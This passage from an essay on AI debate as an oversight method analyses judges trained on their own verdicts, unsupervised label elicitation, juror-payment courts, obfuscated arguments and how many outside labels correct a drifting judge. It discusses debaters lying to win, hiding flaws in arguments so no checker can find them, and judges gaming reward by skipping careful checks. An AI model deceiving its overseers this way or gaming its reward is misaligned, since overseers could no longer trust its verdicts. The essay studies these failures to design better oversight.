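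In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's outlook in the same words for every question but did not state her answers. The task was to classify texts by topic, and her outlook mattered only for texts about companies. On those texts, almost half the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned to predict what Alice would say.

Two standard methods of grouping data, which do not use the consistency condition, made much the same mistakes. The probes mostly found whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activations.

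### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues tried to make better use of what the model already knows. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. To score a set *D*, they hide each label *y*ᵢ in turn, show the model the remaining examples with their labels, and record the probability it gives to the hidden one. The total score is

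*U*(*D*) = *α* Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*),

where *x*ᵢ is the example, *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked correct, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds likeliest, repairs any contradictions and checks the score. It keeps changes that raise the score and, mostly early on, some that lower it.

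Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels. They also tested contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Model's own labels | Outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
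| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
| Telling a blogger's gender from a post | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the last task. In a larger test, the researchers used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet on those labels. Its average score was about the same as that of an assistant trained on production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

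The method failed when the researchers chose a preference that the model had no reason to guess. They generated pairs of poems and counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, and the model's labels were no better than random guesses. This is mildly reassuring about arbitrary rules, because a search guided by pretraining is unlikely to find one this odd, but less so about questions where the truth itself does not stand out.

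The contradiction check also mattered a great deal when the task was to compare two replies. Under this check, if the first reply beats the second, the second cannot also beat the first. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label, much like a judge that always names the first speaker. The check is the same test as swapping the speaking order in a debate, so off-target conventions would pass it too.

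A co-trained judge also has a disadvantage because training changes its parameters, which can change what stands out to it. This method avoids that problem because the pretrained model that scores the labels never changes. Starting the search with a few labels that were all wrong did only moderate harm, but starting with a random label or the model's own first guess for every example often trapped it in a poor solution. A judge that already has a convention is closer to a search that starts with every example labeled.

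### Harder tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that such successes came from unusually favorable data, in which nothing stood out more than truth. The paper tests several methods on less favorable data. One method, bootstrapping, puts a model's labels from one round into the prompt for the next, so it closely resembles a judge that learns from its own verdicts.

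In one test, the methods had to say which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The researchers changed one solution at random, by adding a character who agreed with it, adding punctuation or using an unusual verb tense. Accuracy fell most for the features that stood out most. In another test, the methods had to sort politicians' statements and other public claims by factual correctness or by political leaning, depending on the prompt. These two properties were uncorrelated in the data, yet most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about correctness. An instruction to reward the truth may therefore not be enough to make truth the focal point.

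Canavan and colleagues also varied how many of the training examples were correct, and mixed mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer. Ideally, a method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. No method performed reliably on any of these problems. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding correct labels from an easier task, helped in some cases but not dependably. The models were fairly small, dated from 2024, and answered without writing out their reasoning, so stronger judges may do better. The political result is still a warning for debate, because political sides are easy to see in many of the questions people most want judged.

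### Courts that pay jurors to agree

Some institutions pay people for agreeing with each other and rely on truth to be the focal point. Kleros is an online court that settles disputes over contracts on a blockchain. Jurors deposit the court's own token, and larger deposits improve their chance of selection. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021) write in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* that "the Schelling Point is honesty and fairness" and explain how the payments are meant to support it.

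A juror who votes against the final ruling loses a deposit *D*. The jurors who voted for it share the lost deposits and the fees, which amount to *f* per juror. Suppose there are *M* jurors and one who studies the evidence, at a cost of *e*, votes with the final ruling with probability *p*. A lazy juror who skips the evidence does so with probability *t*. If all the other jurors study the evidence, the expected payoffs are

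honest: (*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*

lazy: (*f* + *D*)(*t*/*p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*.

With three jurors, a fee of 1, a deposit of 2, *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.5, the honest juror earns about 0.98 minus the cost of the work, while the lazy juror loses 0.14. The honest juror therefore makes a profit as long as the work costs less than about 0.98.

These figures depend on what the other jurors do. Suppose they always side with whoever brought the complaint, and nobody appeals. A juror who does the same earns 1 every time without doing any work. A juror who studies the evidence and finds for the other side half the time earns 1 in half the cases and loses 2 in the rest. That is an average loss of 0.5 per case, on top of the effort. Always siding with the complainant is therefore an equilibrium too, and jurors do better in it than in the honest one because they save the effort.

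Lesaege and colleagues concede that many cases have no obvious answer but expect some options to seem more likely than others. Hochgürtel objects that they do not explain why. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would usually have settled, so the cases that reach a court are the ones least likely to have a focal point. The questions that debate is meant for are also among the least likely to have one.

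### The president's suit

Polymarket, a betting site, sends disputed results to a similar system called UMA. Holders of the UMA token vote on what happened, with votes weighted by holdings, and the majority's answer settles the bets. Like Kleros, UMA rewards voters who side with the majority, on the theory that they are voting for the truth.

In 2025, Polymarket's users bet on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. In June he appeared in an outfit that the BBC and Reuters called a suit, but some bettors argued it was not formal enough, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*. UMA's voters considered the question three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that about 93% of the voting power rejected "yes" each time. The market closed as "No" on July 8, after $242 million of trading.

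The votes do not show why so many people agreed. The outfit was a borderline case, and many voters may have honestly thought it was not a suit. But UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit either, and DL News quotes a commenter who treated an earlier "No" as settling the matter. A voter who thought this outfit was a suit would still have had a reason to follow the precedent.

Some voters may also have bet on the result, which would give them a stake in one answer, like the players in the unequal version of Crawford and colleagues' game. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported that the total value of UMA tokens was only $95 million. The ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote. These figures show only that manipulation was possible.

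Another Polymarket dispute ended in a clearer mistake. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* describes a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal. The market resolved to "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement. When users challenged the result, one large token holder cast enough votes to uphold it.

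### Appeals and forks

Kleros lets the losing party appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. The final appeal decides the payments for every round, which gives the first jurors a reason to predict the verdict of a later, larger jury instead of the votes of their current colleagues. This produces what Lesaege and colleagues call the "lone voice of reason" effect. In the example with a fee of 1 and a deposit of 2, a juror who is outvoted two to one but wins on appeal receives all three fees and both lost deposits, or 7 in total.

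Appeals make bribery more expensive and protect against an unlucky choice of jurors. They are less effective against a prejudice that most jurors share, because the larger jury is likely to share it too. As with labels from longer debates, the final verdict still needs some connection to the facts. Appeal fees also grow with the size of the jury, which means that many wrong rulings in small cases will stand.

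A fork goes further and splits the court into two versions, each with its own ruling on the disputed case and its own copy of the tokens. Token holders choose which version to join. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* argues that this ties the tokens' value to something outside the voting, because holders earn fees only if people bring disputes to the version they joined, and people tend to avoid a court that produces injustice. People may also avoid a fork that only a few percent of the community has joined, so holders still have to guess what others will do.

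In 2021, Kleros had no formal way to fork, although its members could have copied the system and tried to persuade others to move. The threat of a fork works only against errors that users can recognise. Someone who hired a programmer, for example, can usually tell whether the website works. Developers who train a debate judge would be in the position of Kleros's users, but they often could not tell that a verdict was wrong.

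## Whether true answers are cheaper to defend than false ones

A judge rewarded only for agreement has no incentive to favor the truth, but debaters might still find true answers easier to defend. Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings but not others. Where it holds, a debater who cares only about winning will usually do better with the truth, so honest judging and its mirror image would no longer be interchangeable.

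### Splitting a claim until someone can check it

Suppose the judge can add two numbers but no more, and the question is the sum of 3, 9, 4, 7, 5, 2, 8 and 6. The right answer is 44, but Alice says 45. She has to state the sum of each half of the list, and the two sums must add up to 45. The true sums are 23 and 21, so at least one of hers must be wrong. She says 23 and 22, and Bob disputes the 22. Alice splits that half again, claiming that 5 and 2 make 7 and that 8 and 6 make 15. Bob disputes the 15, the judge adds 8 and 6 and gets 14, and Alice loses.

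She could have hidden the extra 1 elsewhere in the list, but Bob could have found it there. If she had said 44 and told the truth throughout, every sum that Bob could dispute would have been correct. Even a list of a million numbers takes only about 20 rounds of halving.

Irving and colleagues saw something similar when people debated whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge. In their illustration, Alice truthfully says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, defending "dog", has to say that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the spot. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game, although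 they had only played it informally.

Both games end in a check that the debaters cannot influence. Irving and colleagues point out that without such a check, two debaters could argue forever about a coin toss that nobody reveals. As with the count of primes, which answer wins also depends on what the check tests. If the judge combines two numbers by taking the larger one instead of adding them, the whole list comes to 9. A debater who answers 44 then has to claim that one half of the list comes to 44, then one quarter, then one pair, and loses when the judge looks at the pair. Answers that the judge counts as false are as easy to refute as before, but they now include every answer other than 9.

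The judge also has to trust claims that nobody challenged. When Alice loses the debate over the sum of 8 and 6, the judge has added only one of the four pairs and is relying on the debaters for the rest. It can treat the unchecked sums as right only if it believes Bob would have disputed any wrong ones.

### A judge who trusts too little or too much

In 2020 Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, argued that an honest judge would often have no reason to believe this. By an honest judge he meant one who rules for whichever answer seems more likely after hearing both sides. Catching Alice in a false sum shows that she was wrong about one pair, but Bob's total may be wrong too, especially early in training, when both debaters make many mistakes. A distrustful judge therefore ends up with one verified pair and many unsupported claims. Because splitting the list did not help the judge decide,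 the debaters have no reason to learn to split it.

If Alice answers first, she can take the true answer and leave Bob to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will favour Alice before the argument starts. Demski considered a rule under which whichever debater is caught in a falsehood first loses and the judge otherwise rules honestly, then wrote a dialogue to show what could go wrong. The first debater says that a sum is 92 and offers no support. The second says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41, and invites the first to find the mistake. The first calls the second a liar and explains that the judge trusts whoever goes first, so it will win by default if it says nothing that anyone could refute. The second protests that the game cannot work unless both sides break down their claims, but the rules don't require this, and the first debater wins.

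The more honest debaters have been in the past, the more the judge trusts them, and the less a debater gains by exposing an opponent's mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob exposes a slip in Alice's argument, and that such slips turn up in 20% of arguments for true answers and 80% of arguments for false ones. If the judge had given Alice a 70% chance of being right, that chance falls to 37% and Bob wins. If the judge had given her a 95% chance, it falls only to 83% and Alice still wins.

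Demski agreed that assigning each debater one side of a yes/no question would largely solve the trust problem, because the judge could no longer tell in advance who had the better answer. But many questions have no good yes/no answer, and a distrustful judge would still struggle with the unchecked sums.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, answered with a different instruction for the judge. If no time remains, the judge makes its best guess. If *N* + 1 steps remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of length *N*. If the debaters disagree about a subclaim, they debate it, and the result decides the whole game.

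Under this rule, catching Alice's mistake about 8 and 6 wins the debate, so the judge no longer has to work out how much evidence the mistake gives about the total. The silent debater in Demski's dialogue would lose, because a debater whose reasons go unchallenged beats one who gives none.

Christiano conceded that the assumption would be false at the start of training. Even at the end, one could safely infer only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He called it an open research question how much a judge should conclude from an answer that can survive *N* steps, but he hoped the judge could draw stronger conclusions as *N* grew.

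Christiano also remarked that if debate works, the judge will always favour the better answer at equilibrium. If the judge believes that debate works, this ruling will also be its honest opinion, so Demski's honest judge and Christiano's rule-following judge would agree. Christiano added that this follows from debate working and isn't used to argue that debate works.

A judge's trust in unchallenged claims can partly justify itself, because it rewards debaters for splitting their arguments into parts and attacking false claims. The claims that survive are then more trustworthy. Debaters have no reason to do either if the judge distrusts everything, so that distrust also turns out to be justified. Either habit can sustain itself, as in Rousseau's stag hunt.

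The judge's belief affects only how the debaters behave, so it can't make 8 and 6 add up to 15. A person who believes in debate and can add will still be wrong about some things, and may find out. If a judge learns from its own verdicts, the debaters' behavior will confirm its belief even if it has started accepting whichever number is larger, because they will still split their claims, attack errors and converge on 9.

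### When every argument has a rebuttal

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski looked for a case for debate that did not depend on factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and combining the answers. He assumed instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show a person why it is bad, and that false defeaters have defeaters of their own.

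Demski proposed scoring debates statement by statement. A debater who seems to defeat the previous argument gains 1 point, the other debater loses 2, and either debater may concede for 0. In his example, a person asks how to spend $100. The first debater suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first debater has −2 and the second has +1. The first debater replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues avoid donuts. The judge agrees, the second debater concedes, and both finish on −1.

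The unequal points are meant to stop a beaten debater from arguing on dishonestly. Let *r* be the chance that the other side gets to answer a false rebuttal and defeats it. If the penalty were 1 point, trying the false rebuttal would bring an expected

1 − *r*,

which is never worse than conceding. With a penalty of 2 points it brings

1 − 2*r*,

which is worse than conceding whenever *r* is above one half.

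Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in an exchange below the essay that the same penalty can protect a liar. A debater who could honestly expose a lie might then lose to a false rebuttal. If that would happen more than half the time, the debater does better to concede, and the lie stands. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

Shah then made a more general objection. Suppose that every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing rebuttal. The players then cannot tell from the game which statements are honest, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, for much the same reason that no payoff can distinguish honest judging from its mirror image. Shah expected that in such a game either the second player would always concede or the two would argue until one of them got the last word.

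The outlook is much better if the debate lasts long enough for honest arguments to reach a point that has no convincing false rebuttal. The honest player then gets the last word and wins. Both men agreed that honesty would then be the only equilibrium, and Shah noted that ordinary zero-sum scoring is enough to produce it.

Demski was reluctant to assume that such a point exists. He thought that for any argument, some possible string of text might be a convincing reply, and that it was safer to assume so. He preferred to assume that false rebuttals are harder to find than honest ones. But perfect players would find them anyway, so this assumption doesn't affect the equilibrium. Any guarantee would have to come from training, where debaters search imperfectly and improve in small steps. A debater surrounded by good honest arguments might never start lying, because its first clumsy lies would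 lose. Demski thought it would be hard to become confident in such an argument.

This also removed most of the reason for his scoring rule. The extra penalty matters only if beaten debaters can nearly always find another false rebuttal, and in that case the equilibrium is already at risk. If false rebuttals are hard to find during training, that difficulty should stop endless arguing without the penalty. He concluded that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for his scoring to help.

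In one of his examples, a false argument never reaches a step the judge can check. A debater claims that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. If anyone disputes 2 + 3 = 6, the debater can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on for as long as the debate lasts. Each step looks valid on its own. Forcing the debate to explore both sides' arguments would help, as Shah suggested, because the opponent's short proof would reach a step the judge can check. Christiano's version relies on the judge to stay uncertain about any claim whose argument never reaches such a step.

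Which of these situations applies depends on the judge. A rebuttal is convincing if the judge rules for it, so if a co-trained judge becomes easier to persuade, every honest argument can gain a convincing rebuttal that it did not have before.

### Questions on which the truth costs more

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, expressed some of these conditions mathematically. In their model, the world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the question is about a function of these features. Each debater states an answer, then the two take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The judge knows the prior probability of every possible world, updates correctly on the revealed features, and then estimates the right answer. A debater does better the closer its own answer is to this estimate and the further away its opponent's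 is.

If the right answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate reaches it, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

The hardest questions include some on which honesty takes more work than lying. Suppose the question is whether all 20 bolts on a bridge are sound, each bolt is as likely to be faulty as not, and each debater may inspect ten things. If every bolt is sound, the honest debater can show only ten of them, and the opponent can use his inspections on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the paint. With ten bolts still unchecked, the judge puts the chance that all 20 are sound at 1 in 1,024. But if one bolt is faulty, the honest debater can prove it in a single turn. The effort therefore depends on the form of the claim, and the true answer can be either the easier or the harder one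 to defend.

The difference disappears if debaters can make general claims and challenge each other to refute them. The honest debater can say that all the bolts are sound, and the opponent must then point to a bad one. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to making debate work, but a distrustful judge would ignore them.

Other questions make the judge's opinion unstable. If the question is whether the number of faulty bolts is odd, the judge learns nothing useful until it has seen the last bolt, so the debaters do best by answering "50%" unless one of them can inspect every bolt alone. A liar can also keep raising unlikely problems that each take several turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

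After a short debate, the judge can favour the wrong answer even when each piece of evidence is independent and nobody can misstate it. Under these conditions, each side in the model reveals its strongest evidence first. Suppose ten facts support the true answer, each doubling its odds, and two support the false answer, each multiplying its odds by eight. All the evidence together favours the true answer by 16 to 1. But after two turns each, the judge has seen evidence worth a factor of 4 for the true answer and 64 for the false one, and so favours the false answer by 16 to 1. The judge does not favour the true answer until the seventh round.

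Kovařík and Carey leave lies about the features out of their model on the grounds that debaters have no incentive to lie if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. This is reasonable for a fixed judge, and their model treats the judge as a set of parameters rather than a player. But a judge trained alongside the debaters might lose the ability to run the test.

### Flaws that nobody can find

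Bob's success with the list of numbers depended on knowing which half was wrong. In harder debates, he may know that Alice's conclusion is false but be unable to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can locate the false one. If Bob has to guess which half of the argument contains the error, he has a 1 in 2 chance of being right at each step and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. If he guesses wrong even once, he ends up at a correct subclaim and Alice wins.

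Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023) avoided this by giving up the recursive approach. They required that an honest debater be able to win with not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They describe this as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. Their protocols meet this requirement for a wide class of problems, and the number of human judgements per debate stays constant as the problem grows. For a long legal contract, a person might have to read only a few sentences. However, the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could have checked in full, which loses much of the efficiency of examining only one disputed part.

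*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought recursion back by changing who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither player can find a flaw, Bob wins.

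In code review, for example, Bob may be unable to find the bug in Alice's program, but he can say which parts he doubts. Alice then has to produce tests that would justify more confidence. If she has hidden a bug so well that she cannot find it herself, she also cannot show that Bob's doubts are misplaced.

The main result is that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so Alice must commit to her strategy first. A solution to a game in which one player commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

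A drawback of the protocol is that some true claims lose. Suppose an argument is sound only if all 1,000 of its steps are true. If exactly one step is false and nobody knows which, it is reasonable to give each step a probability of 99.9%, yet the argument doesn't support its conclusion. If every step were true, the same small doubts would still be hard to dismiss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to find a "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An honest prover with such an argument wins against any estimator. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable, so it rejects both.

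The guarantee has already been corrected once, because an earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim. It remains uncertain how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that people should distrust conclusions that depend on many imprecise judgements being exactly right. This is sensible advice, but it means that the method will sometimes reject true conclusions.

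### A slight preference for honesty

Players might also avoid lying because they dislike it. In *Language, Meaning, and Games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) studied players who talk before a coordination game. These players care about their payoffs first and prefer honesty only when lying would give them the same payoff. For a broad class of such games, the paper proves that only the outcome that is best for both players is stable under evolution.

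Roughly, a preference for honesty works by keeping some messages unused. Without it, players stuck in a bad outcome might say anything, leaving no message free to announce a change. If they prefer to announce honestly what they are about to do, nobody in the bad outcome sends the message for the better one. Reactions to that message can then drift until two players who try it both gain.

A self-referential judge gets the same reward for honest judging as for the rival rules, so a tie-breaker could matter more here. Suppose the judge loses a small amount *c* whenever it rules for an answer it believes is false. If its labels always match its current rule, an honest judge earns 1 per debate. A judge that picks answers by alphabetical order and is wrong half the time earns 1 − *c*/2, so honesty is better for any *c* above zero. But if the labels come from an older alphabetical judge, then whenever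 a label is false, following it earns 1 − *c* and ruling honestly earns nothing. Honesty is then better only if *c* exceeds 1, the whole reward for agreement.

A pretrained model may have some disposition of this kind, although training on other rewards could weaken it. Developers could try to add a penalty for dishonesty. Demski imagined a tool that could inspect a network and detect explicit attempts to deceive people. He noted that such a penalty would conflict with ordinary debate if debate requires the second player to invent a plausible lie. Applying the penalty to the judge would avoid this conflict, because the design never requires the judge to rule against what it believes. But the tool would have to recognise dishonesty without relying on the judge's verdicts, so it would be a source of outside information.

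### Whether a co-trained judge would keep checking

The results for recursive debate assume that somebody does the last check correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this check as a question to human judgement. If a co-trained judge answers instead and learns from its own answers, their protocol would lead the estimator to predict the judge's answers. Alice still could not outwit Bob, but both would be arguing about what the judge will say.

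Such a judge could also stop checking. Suppose honest debate has become so common that the first answer is right 98% of the time. A judge that always rules for the first speaker would agree with a careful older copy of itself in 98% of debates. If developers also penalise long reasoning, this shortcut earns more reward than careful checking whenever the penalty for checking exceeds two percentage points of reward. If the judge supplies its own labels, the shortcut loses no reward, so even a tiny length penalty would favour it.

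Irving and colleagues worried about a related cycle among the debaters. Both learn to be honest and gradually forget how to point out lies because they never encounter any. Then one of them starts lying and wins for a while. With a frozen judge, this can correct itself, because the judge can still check claims and a debater who relearns how to expose lies will start winning again. With a co-trained judge that has forgotten how to check, exposing a lie doesn't help a debater win, and the liar's wins become training labels that reinforce the same verdicts.

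None of this has to happen. A neural network may go on checking indefinitely unless something penalises the effort or overwrites the skill. Debaters trained with some randomness will also keep producing occasional lies for the judge to practise on. But if the judge's checking has already gone wrong, practising on its own verdicts cannot correct it.

Recursive debate also makes an outside check much less work. A person can label the last step by adding two numbers, when labeling the whole debate would mean adding a million. Developers could have a person or a calculator judge that step and the co-trained judge do the rest. The judge would still have to base its verdict on the last step's result, and it will learn to do this reliably only if the labels it is trained on depend on that step.

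## Labels from outside the game: how much is needed

A judge that learns only from its own verdicts gets no extra reward for ruling in favour of the truth. If someone with an answer key labels some of the debates, a false verdict in those debates can reduce the judge's reward. Whether the reduction is large enough to change the judge's verdicts depends on how many labels come from the key, how accurate they are and which debates they cover.

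### Outvoting a settled verdict

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a judge has settled on a false verdict in some kind of debate. A share *s* of its labels comes from outside, and each of these is right with probability *q*. The other labels come from an older copy of the judge, which always repeats the false verdict. The judge cannot tell which source will label a given debate, and it earns 1 for matching the label. If it rules for the true answer, it can expect a reward of

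*sq*.

If it keeps to the false verdict, it matches every label from the older copy, and also the outside labels that are wrong. Its expected reward is then

(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *q*) = 1 − *sq*.

The judge therefore gains by switching only if *sq* is greater than one half. With perfect labels, the outside labellers have to supply more than half of all the labels, as in the earlier retraining example, and errors in their labels raise that threshold. If they are right 80% of the time, they have to supply more than 62.5%, and if they are right only half the time, no number of labels is enough.

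Few developers could afford to label most of their debates, but they could make each outside label count for more. If 5% of the labels come from outside and all of them are correct, each must count more than 19 times as much as one of the others, because the remaining 95% repeat the false verdict. In general, the weight has to exceed

(1 − *s*) / [*s*(2*q* − 1)].

| Accuracy of outside labels | Share needed at equal weight | Weight needed if the share is 5% |
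|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 50% | over 19 |
| 90% | over 55.6% | over 23.8 |
| 80% | over 62.5% | over 31.7 |
| 70% | over 71.4% | over 47.5 |
| 60% | over 83.3% | over 95 |

Weighting the outside labels heavily has drawbacks. If 50 of 1,000 labels came from outside and carried half the total weight, a mistake in one of them would do as much damage as 19 mistakes in the self-generated labels. The judge could also memorise those 50 debates without changing how it rules on any others. Developers could instead drop the self-generated labels, which has the same effect as giving the outside ones unlimited weight. The outside labels would then only have to be right more than half the time, but the judge would have 50 examples to learn from instead of 1,000.

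The threshold applies because the older copy's labels keep the judge on its old rule. If each verdict instead serves as its own label, it always matches, and only the outside labels affect training. With 5% of the labels coming from people who are right 80% of the time, a true verdict earns 0.99 on average and a false one earns 0.96, so training favours the truth slightly but steadily. If the other labels are random draws from the judge's own probabilities, as in the earlier retraining example, a judge that starts by giving the true answer a 10% chance passes 50% after 17 rounds and approaches 80%, the accuracy of the outside labels. A few outside labels can therefore have much more effect before a judge's rule locks in than afterwards.

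Measuring a judge takes far fewer labels than retraining it. If developers know the right answers to 400 randomly chosen debates, they can usually estimate the judge's accuracy to within five percentage points, however many self-generated labels it trained on. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their problems, with outside labels, to decide when to stop training. Developers can use these measurements to decide when to go back to an earlier version of the judge, though measuring does not correct it.

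### When only the easy questions have answer keys

Outside labels are easiest to get where debate is least useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge trains on 700 debates about arithmetic and 300 about research plans. An answer key labels the arithmetic debates, and an older judge that always picks the alphabetically earlier answer labels the research plan debates. In both subjects, the alphabetically earlier answer is true half the time.

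| Judge's rule | Labels matched in arithmetic | Labels matched in research plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest everywhere | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| Alphabetical everywhere | 350 | 300 | 650 |
| Honest in arithmetic, alphabetical in research plans | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The answer key supplies 70% of the labels, well over the threshold, yet the judge does best by continuing to judge every research plan by alphabetical order. A judge that could not tell the two subjects apart would do better by judging both honestly. But any competent language model can tell arithmetic from a research plan, so the share of outside labels has to exceed the threshold within each kind of debate the judge can recognise.

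Leaving the research plans unlabelled might work better than using the older judge's labels. The honest judge and the split judge would then both match 700 labels, and the outcome would depend on whether good judgement in arithmetic carries over to research plans. The results of Canavan and colleagues suggest that it does not do so reliably. It is safer to pay experts to label a random sample of the hard debates. Some schemes combine such spot checks with payments for agreement.

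### What a few mistaken verdicts cost

Even a well-trained judge will make some mistakes, and the debaters learn from its verdicts. Lechner and colleagues calculate how many wrong answers those mistakes can cause in a model where the debaters see only the verdicts, never the right answers. Suppose that when every verdict is correct, the best learning method gives *d* wrong answers in the worst case. If up to *k* verdicts are mistaken, in some cases every learning method gives a number of wrong answers proportional to *d* × *k*.

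The proof uses a single yes/no question, for which the debaters have 4*d* possible arguments. Either the answer is no and every argument leads to a verdict of no, or the answer is yes and exactly one argument leads to a verdict of yes. When *d* = 10, there are 40 arguments, and the debaters can try two in each debate, so they need 20 debates to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those 20 debates, they give ten wrong answers and none after that.

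Now suppose the judge wrongly rules no the first five times the decisive argument comes up. The debaters then have to try every argument six times instead of once, which takes 120 debates, and they are still guessing at the answer while they do so. Lechner and colleagues' bound implies that over 200 debates, any method will get at least about 50 answers (25%) wrong on average, even though at most five verdicts (2.5%) are mistaken.

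Ordinary online learning copes much better with bad feedback. There, the learner answers a question and then sees the right answer, apart from *k* occasions when the feedback is wrong. The best methods make at most

*k* + O(√(*kL*) + *L*)

mistakes, where *L* measures how hard the task is to learn with perfect feedback and O( ) hides a constant factor. Over a long run, each piece of bad feedback costs about one extra mistake, so 2.5% bad feedback leads to roughly 2.5% wrong answers. A debate verdict carries less information than a right answer, because it shows only how the judge responded to the particular arguments it heard. A single mistaken verdict can hide the one argument that would have settled the question, and nothing afterwards tells the debaters that their answers are wrong.

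In that proof, an adversary chooses which verdicts to corrupt. Lechner and colleagues also give an example with random errors. Every question has the same unknown answer, and for each question, three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead to the right verdict. Debaters who choose arguments at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts will give fewer than nine wrong answers on average, however long they play. But if the judge rules wrongly in a random third of debates whatever the arguments, the right verdict appears in only

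3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

of them. The verdicts then reveal nothing, and the debaters are wrong half the time, which amounts to 1.5 wrong answers for every mistaken verdict.

These are worst cases, and the debaters in them cooperate to find the truth, so rivalry does not cause the losses. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that limits wrong answers to 16*kd* on average. It runs 4*k* copies of the best learner, gives each verdict to one copy chosen at random, and answers with the majority. The *k* mistaken verdicts can then mislead at most a quarter of the copies. To use this method, developers would have to know roughly how many mistakes to expect, which is another quantity they can estimate only with outside labels.

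### Letting the judge commit first

Even a judge with an answer key can get stuck ignoring worthless arguments, because neither the judge nor the debaters gain by changing alone.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that the order in which the players choose their strategies can remove this problem. Their game has a single debater, the prover, who always argues for yes. The verifier acts as the judge and gets a higher reward the closer its verdict is to the correct label. They want the verifier to accept every true yes when the prover makes the right case for it (completeness) and to reject every false yes whatever the prover says (soundness).

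If both players choose their strategies at once, before seeing the question, a complete and sound arrangement is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can adapt to use any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best to reveal nothing, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone. If the verifier chooses first, every equilibrium is complete and sound, provided such an arrangement is possible. The verifier can then abandon a useless arrangement without waiting for the prover to change, because it can count on the prover to adapt. But it has to commit before it sees the question, or it could simply commit to the right answer and ignore the prover.

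This result depends on the true labels. The verifier leaves the useless arrangement because it would be right more often under a sound one. A judge that supplies its own labels already gets full reward, so letting it commit first would only determine which convention the debaters have to learn.

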